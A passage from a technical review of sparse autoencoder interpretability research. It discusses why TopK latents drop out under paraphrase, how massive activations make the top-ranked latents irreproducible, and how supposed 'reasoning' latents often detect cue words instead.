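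The latents called "rare" here are more frequent than about three-quarters of the larger SAE's live latents. Of its 11,892 live latents, about 8,760 were active on less than 0.5% of vectors, and the researchers left these out because they were active too seldom for a stable estimate. The concepts at the edge of coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet, which occur once in a million tokens or less, are thousands of times rarer than the "rare" latents tested.

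Because width and k grew together in this comparison, the researchers separated their effects by training SAEs with every combination of three widths and three values of k. Averaged over width, the sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.591 at k = 64 and 0.497 at k = 128. Averaged over k, it was 0.575, 0.589 and 0.570 from the narrowest SAE to the widest. The decline thus appears to come from k rather than width. Reconstruction still improved as k rose, with squared error at the largest width falling from 1.35 to 0.89.

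The paper gives only these averages, and they are hard to reconcile with the main comparison. The widest SAEs averaged 0.570 over the three values of k but scored 0.585 at k = 128 in the first table. If both numbers came from the same evaluation, these SAEs were slightly less sensitive at smaller k rather than more. An appendix lists 0.454 for the same width and k, which would fit a steady decline, but the paper doesn't explain why this score differs from the one in the first table.

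### How a small change switches a latent off

A TopK latent is active if its pre-activation is positive and among the k highest. Suppose an SAE has four latents and k = 2, with these pre-activations:

| Latent | Original text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Latents A and B are active on the original, and A and C are active on the paraphrase. The pre-activation of B fell by only 0.1, but this put it below the TopK cutoff, so its output fell from 2.1 to zero. The pre-activation of A fell by twice as much, but A stayed active because it was far above the cutoff. An analyst comparing the two lists of labels would think that one concept had vanished and another had appeared.

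The distance to the cutoff is the latent's margin:

margin of latent i = uᵢ − (the kth highest pre-activation among the other latents)

On the original text, A has a margin of 5.0 − 2.0 = 3.0 and B has a margin of 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1. On the paraphrase, B's margin is 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, so the SAE no longer selects it. A latent can drop out because its own pre-activation falls, because another latent's rises, or both.

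Pre-activations near the cutoff are closer together at larger k. A few latents have much higher pre-activations than the rest, but many further down the ranking have similar ones. Huang and colleagues call a text near-cutoff if the gap between the kth and (k + 1)th pre-activations is below 0.01. The share of such texts rose from 10% at k = 32 to 27% at k = 64 and 54% at k = 128, but hardly changed with width.

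Margins on the original text also predicted which latents would drop out. Huang and colleagues sorted the selected latents into eight equal groups by margin. In the group nearest the cutoff, 94.1% were inactive on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% in the group farthest from it. The probability that a latent that dropped out had a smaller margin than one that stayed was 0.728 in layer 8 and between 0.747 and 0.850 in six other layers of GPT-2 (0.5 would mean that margins had no predictive value).

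The 94.1% probably overstates how often active latents disappear. The eight groups contain about 37,760 cases, or 128 for each of 295 pairs of texts, so they seem to include every selected latent, even those that had a negative pre-activation and were never active. The rates in the eight groups would also imply a predictive score of about 0.90 for layer 8, above the reported 0.728, so the two analyses evidently covered different cases.

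A latent can also drop out without being displaced by another. Huang and colleagues note that at large k, the kth highest pre-activation is often below zero. Fewer than k latents are then active, and a latent drops out when its own pre-activation falls to zero. They distinguish this from displacement but don't say how many losses were of each kind.

Other models showed smaller declines. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare-latent sensitivity fell from 0.987 to 0.929 as width and k both rose fourfold. In Gemma-2-9B, sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647 as width rose fourfold and k stayed at 64. There was no increase in near-cutoff texts in Gemma-2-9B, so crowding at the cutoff can't account for its decline.

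### Two opposite results about L0

Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with L0 and falls with width, whereas Huang and colleagues found that it falls with k and hardly depends on width. The two studies chose examples differently, which probably explains much of their disagreement over L0. For each latent, Tian and colleagues used 15 passages, including the 10 on which it fired most strongly. Huang and colleagues also counted weak activations, and a larger k adds many of these.

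For a given set of pre-activations, raising k from 32 to 128 cannot switch off any latent, because everything in the top 32 is also in the top 128. It can add as many as 96 weaker latents, which are less likely to survive rewording and so pull the average down. In the GPT-2 margin groups, latents with average ranks of 10, 41 and 104 dropped out 0.6%, 20% and 90% of the time, respectively. The SAEs in the experiment were trained separately for each k, so their pre-activations differed, but the same effect probably contributed. An analyst can avoid most of the instability by reading only the strongest latents, but this means ignoring weak concepts.

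### Training latents to keep their rank

Huang and colleagues' repair, pairwise rank stabilization, adds a term to the reconstruction loss. For every latent active on a text, it compares the latent's pre-activation on the paraphrase, u′, with those of the R latents ranked just below the cutoff there:

extra loss = λ × average of max(0, γ − (u′ − B))

B is a smoothed average of those R pre-activations that gives more weight to the higher ones, and γ is the margin by which the latent should exceed B. The chosen settings were R = 8, γ = 0.01 and λ = 0.004. A latent just below the cutoff may still exceed B by more than γ and so add nothing to the loss. The term therefore acts mainly on latents that have fallen further.

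The repair raised rare-latent sensitivity from 0.585 to 0.707 on the texts used to choose the settings. On 856 new texts, sensitivity rose from 0.467 to 0.555, a gain of 8.83 percentage points, while reconstruction error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The unrepaired SAEs scored 12 points lower on the new texts than on the first set, so the choice of texts affects sensitivity more than the repair does.

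A more direct approach, training the SAE to widen the gap at the cutoff for every text, halved the share of near-cutoff texts but quadrupled the reconstruction error and lowered sensitivity to 0.428. Rank stabilization left the near-cutoff share at 54%, so its benefit came from changing which latents stay above the cutoff rather than from widening the gap.

Much of that benefit may come from latents firing more readily on any text. In a separate check, the share of active rare latents that stayed active on a paraphrase of the same text rose from 0.690 to 0.755. The share that were active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text rose almost as much, from 0.452 to 0.507. The gap between these shares, which an analyst needs to tell texts apart, grew by only one percentage point.

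The sensitivity of 0.452 before the repair is surprisingly high for latents that are supposedly active on at most 5% of vectors. The likely reason is that the SAEs learned from single-token vectors, while the averaged vector of a whole text seems to activate some of these latents whatever the text is about. Sensitivity for single tokens could be quite different.

The repair also transferred poorly, gaining 1.7 points on Qwen and losing 0.8 on Gemma. Perfect sensitivity would be the wrong goal for some latents. One that detects a particular word or sentence structure should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that feature. For this reason, researchers also use paraphrases to check whether supposed reasoning latents merely respond to wording. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the latents that dropped out represented concepts a person would recognise.

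### Thresholds instead of ranks

BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs have cutoffs too, but after training the other latents no longer determine where they lie.

| Objective | Margin of latent i when the SAE is in use |
|---|---|
| TopK | uᵢ − kth highest pre-activation among the other latents |
| BatchTopK | uᵢ − one threshold θ shared by all latents |
| JumpReLU | uᵢ − the latent's own threshold θᵢ |

Bussmann and colleagues set BatchTopK's θ to the smallest activation kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. With θ = 1.9 in the four-latent example, A, B and C would be active on both versions of the text. With θ = 2.05, B would still drop out and C would still appear, because each crosses the threshold independently of the other. *Sparse but Wrong* found that as L0 rises, BatchTopK's threshold falls, which admits weaker activations, while JumpReLU's thresholds rise and vary more between latents.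 The encoder's offsets also rise, and the higher JumpReLU thresholds may partly compensate for this.

Similarly, JumpReLU latents are more likely to drop out when their activations are barely above their thresholds. Huang and colleagues tested a Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE on 9,174 cases in which a latent was active on the original text. Of the latents closest to their thresholds, 61.8% were silent on the paraphrase, compared with 1.5% of those farthest away. They did not compare JumpReLU and TopK SAEs of the same width and L0, so the experiment can't show which design is more stable.

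Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a rough comparison using random noise instead of paraphrases. In an ordinary TopK SAE on a one-layer language model, the median gap at the cutoff was 0.0001. They then trained SAEs with noise added before the selection step, ran each token through twice, and measured overlap as the number of latents selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. With an initial noise level of about 0.08, the overlap was 0.26 for TopK, 0.19 for BatchTopK and 0.72 for JumpReLU, compared with 0.07 expected by chance. This favours separate thresholds, but training could change the noise level in each SAE, and the BatchTopK SAE still ranked latents across a batch.

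Even in SAEs that use thresholds, latents often become inactive when a phrase gains a detail. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, compared the latents active on a noun, such as "shovel", with and without adjectives such as "yellow" in front of it. Adding an adjective typically deactivated between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents. If latents worked like a list of properties, it would add some and remove none. A TopK SAE with all k places filled has to drop one latent for every new one, but the SAEs in this experiment included threshold designs, which have no such limit.

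Absorption by a latent for the more specific phrase could explain some of the losses. Bolik and colleagues doubt it is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed a similar pattern. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active in an earlier layer. About 80% of these had pre-activations near zero on the noun, and few had strongly negative ones. The model may therefore have represented the property in an earlier layer and then weakened it. If so, the lost latents reflect a real change in the activations.

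## Massive activations: one strong direction dominates the rankings

Paraphrase tests change the text and keep the SAE. Researchers can also do the reverse by retraining the SAE from a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, and keeping the text. If a latent represents something in the language model, it should appear in both runs.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs trained on identical data in the same order. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a single latent in the other SAE. Only 42% of latents were shared on Pythia-160M, and 30% in a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B. Wider dictionaries and a larger k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more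 than TopK SAEs. Many unshared latents had accurate labels, so one run can miss interpretable concepts that another finds.

Later work suggested that the unstable latents matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and switching them off did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. But firing frequency predicts stability only weakly. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which latents of a TopK SAE would recur. Frequency alone scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance, while similarity to neighbouring latents in the same dictionary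 scored 0.82.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the most important latents are the least reproducible, so a latent's importance doesn't show that it is safe to rely on.

### A few tokens with enormous activations

One direction dominates the rankings because a few values in the model's activations are extremely large. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an entry of an activation vector massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024). In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in the same two entries of the vector, on the first token of a text and on the first full stop or line break.

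The values of massive activations hardly depend on the input text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model could no longer predict text, but replacing them with their averages made almost no difference. They seem to act as constants the model needs. The model's attention heads, which move information between tokens, direct most of their attention to the tokens that carry these values, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

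*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that one or two early blocks of the model add the massive values and a few late blocks cancel them. The affected entries rise together in nearly fixed proportions, so the massive activations on different tokens all point in about the same direction.

This direction becomes the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which the activations vary most. Suppose the activations of ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, and 1.4% of tokens have an extra component of strength 50 along one direction. That component adds a variance of

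0.014 × 0.986 × 50² ≈ 34.5

which is 97% of the new total of 35.5. Delisle and Tan classed 1.4% of GPT-2's tokens as unusually large, and PC1 accounts for about 97% of the variance in its middle layer. In the ten models they studied, the share ranged from 70% to 99.9%. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a related bound for the raw activations of a single text: if one token has squared length M and the others have a combined squared length R, a single direction must account for at least M/(M + R) of the total.

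PC1 is vital to the model but carries little information about the text. When Delisle and Tan fixed it at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4. Yet removing PC1 from the activations changed the average accuracy of linear probes on four text-classification tasks by less than 0.2 percentage points in every model tested.

### The fifty highest-ranked latents

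Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with k = 64 on each model's middle layer, using several seeds. They measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. Analysts rank latents by such measures to decide which ones to inspect when they trace a computation or look for the cause of a classifier's bias. A latent counted as recurring if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some latent in the other run.

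In GPT-2, about 3 of the 50 most important latents recurred, compared with about 23 of 50 chosen at random. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 has the smallest share of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

The reversal occurs only at the top of the ranking. Across whole dictionaries, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation, which is more consistent with Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable latents carry most of the signal. They also standardised the activations before training, which may have reduced PC1's dominance.

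Almost all of GPT-2's top 50 latents point partly along PC1. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles because several together cover that direction. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of its working latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

### Why TopK allows many answers

A pair of latents can reproduce a strong direction v without either one pointing along it. Let u be any direction perpendicular to v, and let the decoder columns be

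d₁ = 0.5v + 0.87u and d₂ = 0.5v − 0.87u

Both latents fire at 100 to reproduce 100v exactly, because their u components cancel. A single latent along v firing at 100 gives the same result. The two solutions score equally under TopK as long as each uses at most k active latents.

Another run could replace u with a different perpendicular direction. Its reconstruction would also be perfect, but its latents would have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with d₁ and d₂, so none would count as a match. Since the angle can vary too, there are infinitely many exact solutions. Delisle and Tan prove this for a strong direction that occurs on its own.

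The example also explains the high importance scores. Setting d₂ to zero leaves 50v + 87u, which has half the required strength along v and a large unwanted component along u. Delisle and Tan reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four of the affected models by removing only the parts of the top latents' contributions that lay outside PC1. These latents rank high largely because they cancel one another in the SAE, so their ranks are little evidence of which concepts the model uses.

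In practice the solutions are not quite equivalent. When the researchers started training with one latent already pointing along PC1, the typical number of tiles in GPT-2 fell from 65 to one, and 68% of the top 50 recurred. But the error outside PC1 rose by about a tenth, so the tiles evidently help reconstruct more than PC1. Doubling the dictionary's width still left 64 tiles, so a shortage of latents does not explain them.

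The ranking method is partly responsible. Researchers can replace each of a latent's positive activations with another positive value it takes elsewhere, rather than with zero. By this measure, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any change to the SAE, though only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. Rankings based on probes have a different weakness, which is that they miss the effects of latents that don't fire on the tokens the probe reads. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined 548 cases in which setting a latent to zero had a noticeable effect. In 213 of them, the latent never fired on the final token, the only one the probe read.

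### How an L1 charge selects one answer

An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it is proportional to the sum of the activations. In the example, the penalty is 200λ for the tilted pair and 100λ for the aligned latent. For any exact reconstruction of a single direction, the aligned solution has the lowest possible sum. If the strength can also be negative, the SAE needs two latents pointing in opposite directions, because activations cannot be negative. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives the same result for an ordinary SAE with one-dimensional data, where the best dictionary has one latent if the signal is sparse and an opposite pair if it is dense. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) found many such pairs among latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens.

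Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2. The share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and the error outside PC1 did not increase.

With the L1 penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, although the simple argument suggests that a single aligned latent should have replaced them. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now recurred across runs, compared with 3% before. The penalty therefore led different runs to produce a shared set of directions, most of which were not PC1 itself. The result also depends on the training settings. In a separate GPT-2 experiment with clipped gradients, the same L1 coefficient left almost no latents active.

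The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents that recurred under each objective. For this comparison, the researchers ranked only the 1,500 latents with the largest mean squared activations, so some TopK results differ from those in the main experiment.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
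| GPT-2 | 97.0% | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.4% | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.7% | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.4% | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU all did badly where PC1 was most dominant, although the JumpReLU SAEs used thresholds that were reset on a schedule instead of learned. The Gated results are erratic. A Gated SAE's L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it doesn't constrain parameters that affect only the size of the activations. Penalizing the activations themselves raised GPT-2's figure from 11% to 98%. On Pythia-6.9B, increasing the gate penalty from 7 to 8 was enough to raise the figure from 15% to 77%.

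L1 training has the clearest bias against weak features, and it is the only objective that gave reproducible top latents in every model. This reproducibility does not make its dictionaries more complete, because two runs can agree perfectly and both omit the same weak features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison at about 60 active latents, an L1 SAE also explained less variance than a TopK SAE (83% against 89%). Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK avoided this drop in explained variance on GPT-2, but weak features contribute so little to the reconstruction error that some could have disappeared without noticeably changing it.

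### How explained variance hides the missing content

The strong direction also distorts the usual measure of an SAE's quality. Let w be PC1's share of the variance. Let E be the fraction of all variance that the SAE fails to explain, E₁ the fraction it fails to explain along PC1, and E₂ the fraction it fails to explain in all other directions. Then

E = wE₁ + (1 − w)E₂

SAEs reproduce PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

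E₂ / E ≈ 1 / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is 0.99888, so the factor is 1/0.00112, or about 893. The SAEs leave 0.037% of the total variance unexplained. Multiplying this by 893 gives 33%, which matches what Delisle and Tan measured outside PC1. An SAE can therefore explain 99.96% of the total variance and still miss a third of the variance outside one nearly constant signal. In GPT-2, the SAEs explain 99.6% of the total variance but miss 14% of the variance outside PC1.

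The factor is the same for all SAEs trained on the same activations, as long as each reproduces PC1 well. Explained variance then still ranks the SAEs correctly but makes large differences look tiny. If one SAE reproduces PC1 less well, the ranking can also be wrong. Whitening, which rescales the activations to make the variance in different directions more equal, reduced the error outside PC1 by 39% on Qwen-2.5-7B but multiplied the total error by 2.4.

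Published SAEs are often less affected, because their developers normalised the activations or left out special tokens. The median factor was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, but 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

### Removing the direction before training

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, is to subtract each activation's PC1 component before passing the remainder to the SAE. The SAE learns to reconstruct this remainder, and they add the original component back to the reconstruction before passing the result to the language model.

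In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8–4.9% in the others. Replacing Qwen's activations with the SAE's output also did 44% less damage to its predictions.

Much of Qwen's improvement probably comes from freeing active latents to represent other features. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of a standard SAE's 64 active latents were partly aligned with PC1. In Qwen, the average was 27 even on ordinary tokens. Under TopK, those latents take slots that weaker features could have used.

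Analysts with an existing SAE can exclude latents that are even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking. This removed 0.7–3.9% of working latents, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recurred. For GPT-2, ignoring the first token of each text when computing importance was nearly as effective, because that token carries most of the massive activations. This would not be enough for Qwen, where PC1 still accounts for 99.7% of the variance without the first token.

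The corrected rankings also gave better latents for changing the model's behaviour. In one test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 latents to make a model switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. Leaving out the PC1-aligned latents raised the success rate from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B and from 0% to 9% on GPT-2. But when small sets of latents were used to classify text, bypass changed their average accuracy by less than one percentage point. Those classifiers choose their latents using labelled examples, so a misleading importance ranking does not affect them.

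The Gemma models gained little from either remedy. Their success rate on the verb test was about 65% throughout, and bypass raised the share of recurring top latents only from 87% to 93.5% in the smaller model and from 92% to 94.5% in the larger. These shares also depend on how latents are ranked. When importance was estimated from gradients instead of by setting latents to zero, fewer than half of the top 50 recurred in either model before bypass.

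Across whole dictionaries, only 44–68% of latents recurred with bypass, about the same as without it. Massive activations explain why unstable latents reach the top of the list, but most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found must have other causes.

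## Reasoning features: word cues reported in place of the behaviour

A behaviour such as reasoning may put a little strength on each of many directions, whereas massive activations put most of the variance on one. If the behaviour's strength on each direction is below the cut-off set by the sparsity penalty, an SAE can miss it even though it is common and strong overall. The SAE may still have a latent for a word that tends to accompany the behaviour, such as "wait" in text where a model checks its own steps. An analyst looking for reasoning could find that latent and label it "reasoning".

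### A cue and a spread-out behaviour

Ma and colleagues describe this possibility with a simple model, in which the activation vector on reasoning text is

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that differs between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the order of the steps. It varies at random over m further directions (k − 1 in the paper's notation), all perpendicular to v₁ and to each other. Its average squared length is 1, and b sets its strength. The SAE has an ideal dictionary with one latent along each direction, so any information it loses is lost because of the sparsity rule.

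The squared length of each part is its energy. Shrinkage under an L1 penalty leaves the cue with an energy of (a − λ/2)². For the spread-out part, the theorem gives an upper limit on the average energy kept:

energy kept ≤ b² × √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

The quantity u is the cut-off λ/2 divided by b/√m, where b/√m is the typical strength of the spread-out part along one direction. As m grows, u grows and the limit falls exponentially.

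Suppose the cue and the spread-out part each have an energy of 1, m is 100 and λ is 0.4, so the cut-off is 0.2. The cue's latent fires at 0.8 and keeps 64% of the cue's energy. The spread-out part has a typical strength of 0.1 along each direction, so about five of its 100 latents fire on an average token. Since u is 2, the theorem limits the energy kept from the spread-out part to about 5%. The exact formula in the proof gives 1.2%.

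The table extends the example to other numbers of directions and other objectives. The fixed penalty is c = 0.04, which also gives a cut-off of 0.2. The TopK column assumes no other features compete for the 32 active latents.

| Directions (m) | L1, λ = 0.4 | Fixed penalty, c = 0.04 | TopK, k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 98% | 100% |
| 25 | 15% | 80% | 100% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 26% | 79% |
| 400 | under 0.001% | 0.1% | 37% |

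The same latents fire under L1 and under the fixed penalty, so the difference between those columns is entirely due to shrinkage. Most current SAEs don't have shrinkage, so the L1 theorem overestimates how much they would lose.

Ma and colleagues also prove a limit for TopK. The share of the spread-out energy that it keeps is on average at most

(k/m) × (2 ln(2m) + 2)

If k stays fixed, this share approaches zero as m grows, while the cue is kept as long as it is among the k strongest. However, the upper limit on this share is loose. With k = 32, the limit falls below 100% only when the behaviour covers more than about 500 directions, and it is still about 30% at 2,000 directions.

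For a tool to report a word cue in place of the behaviour, the two only have to occur together, whereas feature absorption requires one concept to be a special case of another.

### How the candidates were chosen

Ma and colleagues then tested supposed reasoning latents in 22 configurations, most of them combinations of a model, a layer and a set of reasoning texts. The 14 main ones used two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One set of texts contained difficult mathematics problems with worked solutions, and the other general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison text came from the Pile, a large collection drawn mostly from the web.

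They cut the texts into 64-token passages and scored each latent by its highest activation in each passage. They then ranked the latents by Cohen's d (the difference between the average scores on reasoning and ordinary text, divided by the standard deviation of the scores) and kept the top 100.

This procedure could favour word cues regardless of the objective used to train the SAE. A latent that fires strongly on one word gets a higher score than one that fires weakly throughout a passage. The two kinds of text also differ in subject and style, so a latent for mathematical vocabulary could rank highly. In the Gemma 3 models, the two sets of reasoning texts had only 11 to 32 of 100 candidates in common, which suggests that many candidates reflected the particular dataset.

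### Inserting a few words

For each candidate latent, the researchers listed the tokens on which it fired most strongly. They inserted three of these tokens, or a few short sequences, into ordinary passages and measured how much the latent's activation rose. They tried eight ways of inserting them and used the largest effect.

| Configurations | Candidates with at least a small rise (d ≥ 0.2) | Candidates with a large rise (d ≥ 0.8) |
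|---|---|---|
| 14 main configurations | 45–90% | 23–66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B | 43–56% | 1–8% |
| Gemma-3-4B, two other ranking methods | 95–96% | 59–65% |

The paper's headline range of 45–90% includes small effects. When the rise is only 0.2 standard deviations, the activations with and without the inserted words still largely overlap, so a rise of that size doesn't show that the latent is a word detector. Large effects are better evidence, and they are common in Gemma 3 but rare in Gemma 2. The SAEs for both families use JumpReLU, so the type of objective does not explain the difference.

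Averages across candidates can also mislead when a few very active latents dominate them, as in one layer of Gemma-3-12B. Inserting words there raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost the 558 measured on reasoning text. The median activation rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 measured on reasoning text.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some candidate latents barely responded to inserted words. Ma and colleagues tested up to 20 of these per configuration with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model. They gave Gemini the texts and tokens that activated a latent, and Gemini proposed what pattern the latent detected. It then wrote texts that had this pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning texts to avoid the pattern. A text without reasoning counted against the latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original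 examples. A paraphrase counted against it if it produced less than 5% of that activation. The search stopped once there were three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in eight other configurations qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One latent in Gemma-3-4B responded to sentences that state a purpose and then a sequence of necessary steps. It fired on directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple, but not on a reworded passage about why AI systems struggle with humour.

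The counterexamples are good evidence that the label "reasoning" is too broad for these latents, but weaker evidence that the latents have nothing to do with reasoning. Some of the texts meant to contain no reasoning describe a plan, such as how to pack fragile china, and planning is arguably a form of reasoning. Some paraphrases also remove the deliberation. One turned a passage about working out how to answer a question on AI research into a plain statement about current trends.

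Three failures found by a deliberate search also don't show how often a latent fails on ordinary text. In the GPT-2 experiments, paraphrasing switched off many latents unrelated to reasoning. Running the same search against a linear probe or latents for simpler concepts would show how unusual these failures are.

### Steering

In a small additional experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened each of the top three candidates in one layer of Gemma-3-12B and measured the model's accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

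| | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Latent 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Latent 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Latent 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, but two of the latents reduced GPQA accuracy by 18 and 24 points. None of the latents improved either score. The drops don't show that the latents represent reasoning, because adding twice a latent's highest activation can disrupt a model in many ways.

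Improvements from steering would also be hard to interpret. In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) steered the DeepSeek-trained Llama model with latents that drew on a wide stretch of earlier text. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose by 4.6 points, compared with 3.6 points when they steered with randomly chosen latents.

Lin and colleagues' measure of how widely a latent draws on earlier text may be more useful than steering for sorting candidates. They calculate how much a small change to each preceding token would affect the latent's activation, then compute the entropy of these influences. The entropy is zero if only one token matters and 7 bits if 128 tokens matter equally. When a latent that depended on context was paired with one that responded to particular tokens, the context-dependent latent scored higher in 73–84% of pairs.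 The measure doesn't require labels or a language model's judgement, but a latent can draw on a wide context without being a reasoning feature.

### Is the sparsity rule responsible?

Ma and colleagues can't answer this question from their experiments, because they tested existing SAEs without varying λ, k or width while holding the rest fixed. The link to sparsity depends on the theorem, which assumes that the dictionary's directions are fixed in advance, but an SAE learns its directions during training. Suppose reasoning usually takes one of a few recurring forms, such as checking a result or dividing a problem into parts. The SAE could learn a latent for each form, pointing along the combination of directions that the form uses. With the numbers in the example, each of these latents would fire at about 0.8 and keep 64% of the energy, as much as the cue's latent does. The model excludes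 this case by assuming that the behaviour varies at random, so no combination recurs.

Trained SAEs do adapt to some concepts that cover several dimensions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B. They examined concepts such as colours, temperatures and days of the week, which the model arranges along curves or surfaces. Representing a concept took more latents than it had dimensions, and these latents overlapped, each covering only part of the range. For years, some latents responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

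A missing reasoning latent therefore doesn't prove that the SAE has discarded the information. But each of these concepts spans only a few dimensions, and Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Their results may not apply to a behaviour spread over hundreds of directions.

The definition of a genuine reasoning feature is also strict. One latent must fire reliably on reasoning, stay inactive when associated words appear in other text, and remain stable when the wording or style changes. Perhaps no direction in the language model meets these conditions, because deduction, planning and backtracking may be separate features. Harmful intent may be a composite concept too. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the information could be distributed over many latents or represented nonlinearly. A linear probe could help settle whether a suitable direction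 exists. If one probe detected reasoning in new wordings and did not respond to the cue words alone, the model would have a direction that the SAE had missed.

There is some evidence for narrower reasoning concepts. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B using each passage's average activation vector instead of the vector for each token. Averaging weakens brief cues. A word with strength 1 on one token of a 64-token passage adds only 0.016 to the average, while a pattern with strength 0.2 on every token still averages 0.2.

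Wang and colleagues then looked for latents that detect backtracking, where a writer abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the best latent from an SAE trained on averages still detected 66% of the backtracking passages, while the two SAEs trained on single tokens detected under 5%. All three had 65,536 latents and used BatchTopK with k = 128. The token-level SAEs could use 128 latents on every token, whereas the SAE trained on averages had 128 for the whole passage, so a tighter sparsity limit probably doesn't explain why the token-level SAEs failed. The reconstruction target seems to matter more here.

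The improvement is smaller on a broader measure covering five kinds of reasoning. This measure averages the share of passages a latent detects without their cue words and the share of cue-only passages it correctly ignores. A latent that never fired would score 50%. The ordinary token-level SAE scored 46.6%, and a version trained to keep its latents consistent between neighbouring tokens scored 25.9%. SAEs trained to reconstruct a passage's average and also predict the average of a neighbouring passage scored between 59% and 64%, which is better but still far from reliable.

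### The shapes of concept that each SAE can isolate

A concept's shape in activation space can also prevent a latent from isolating it, whether or not the concept is weak. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) works out where a latent can fire under each type of encoder.

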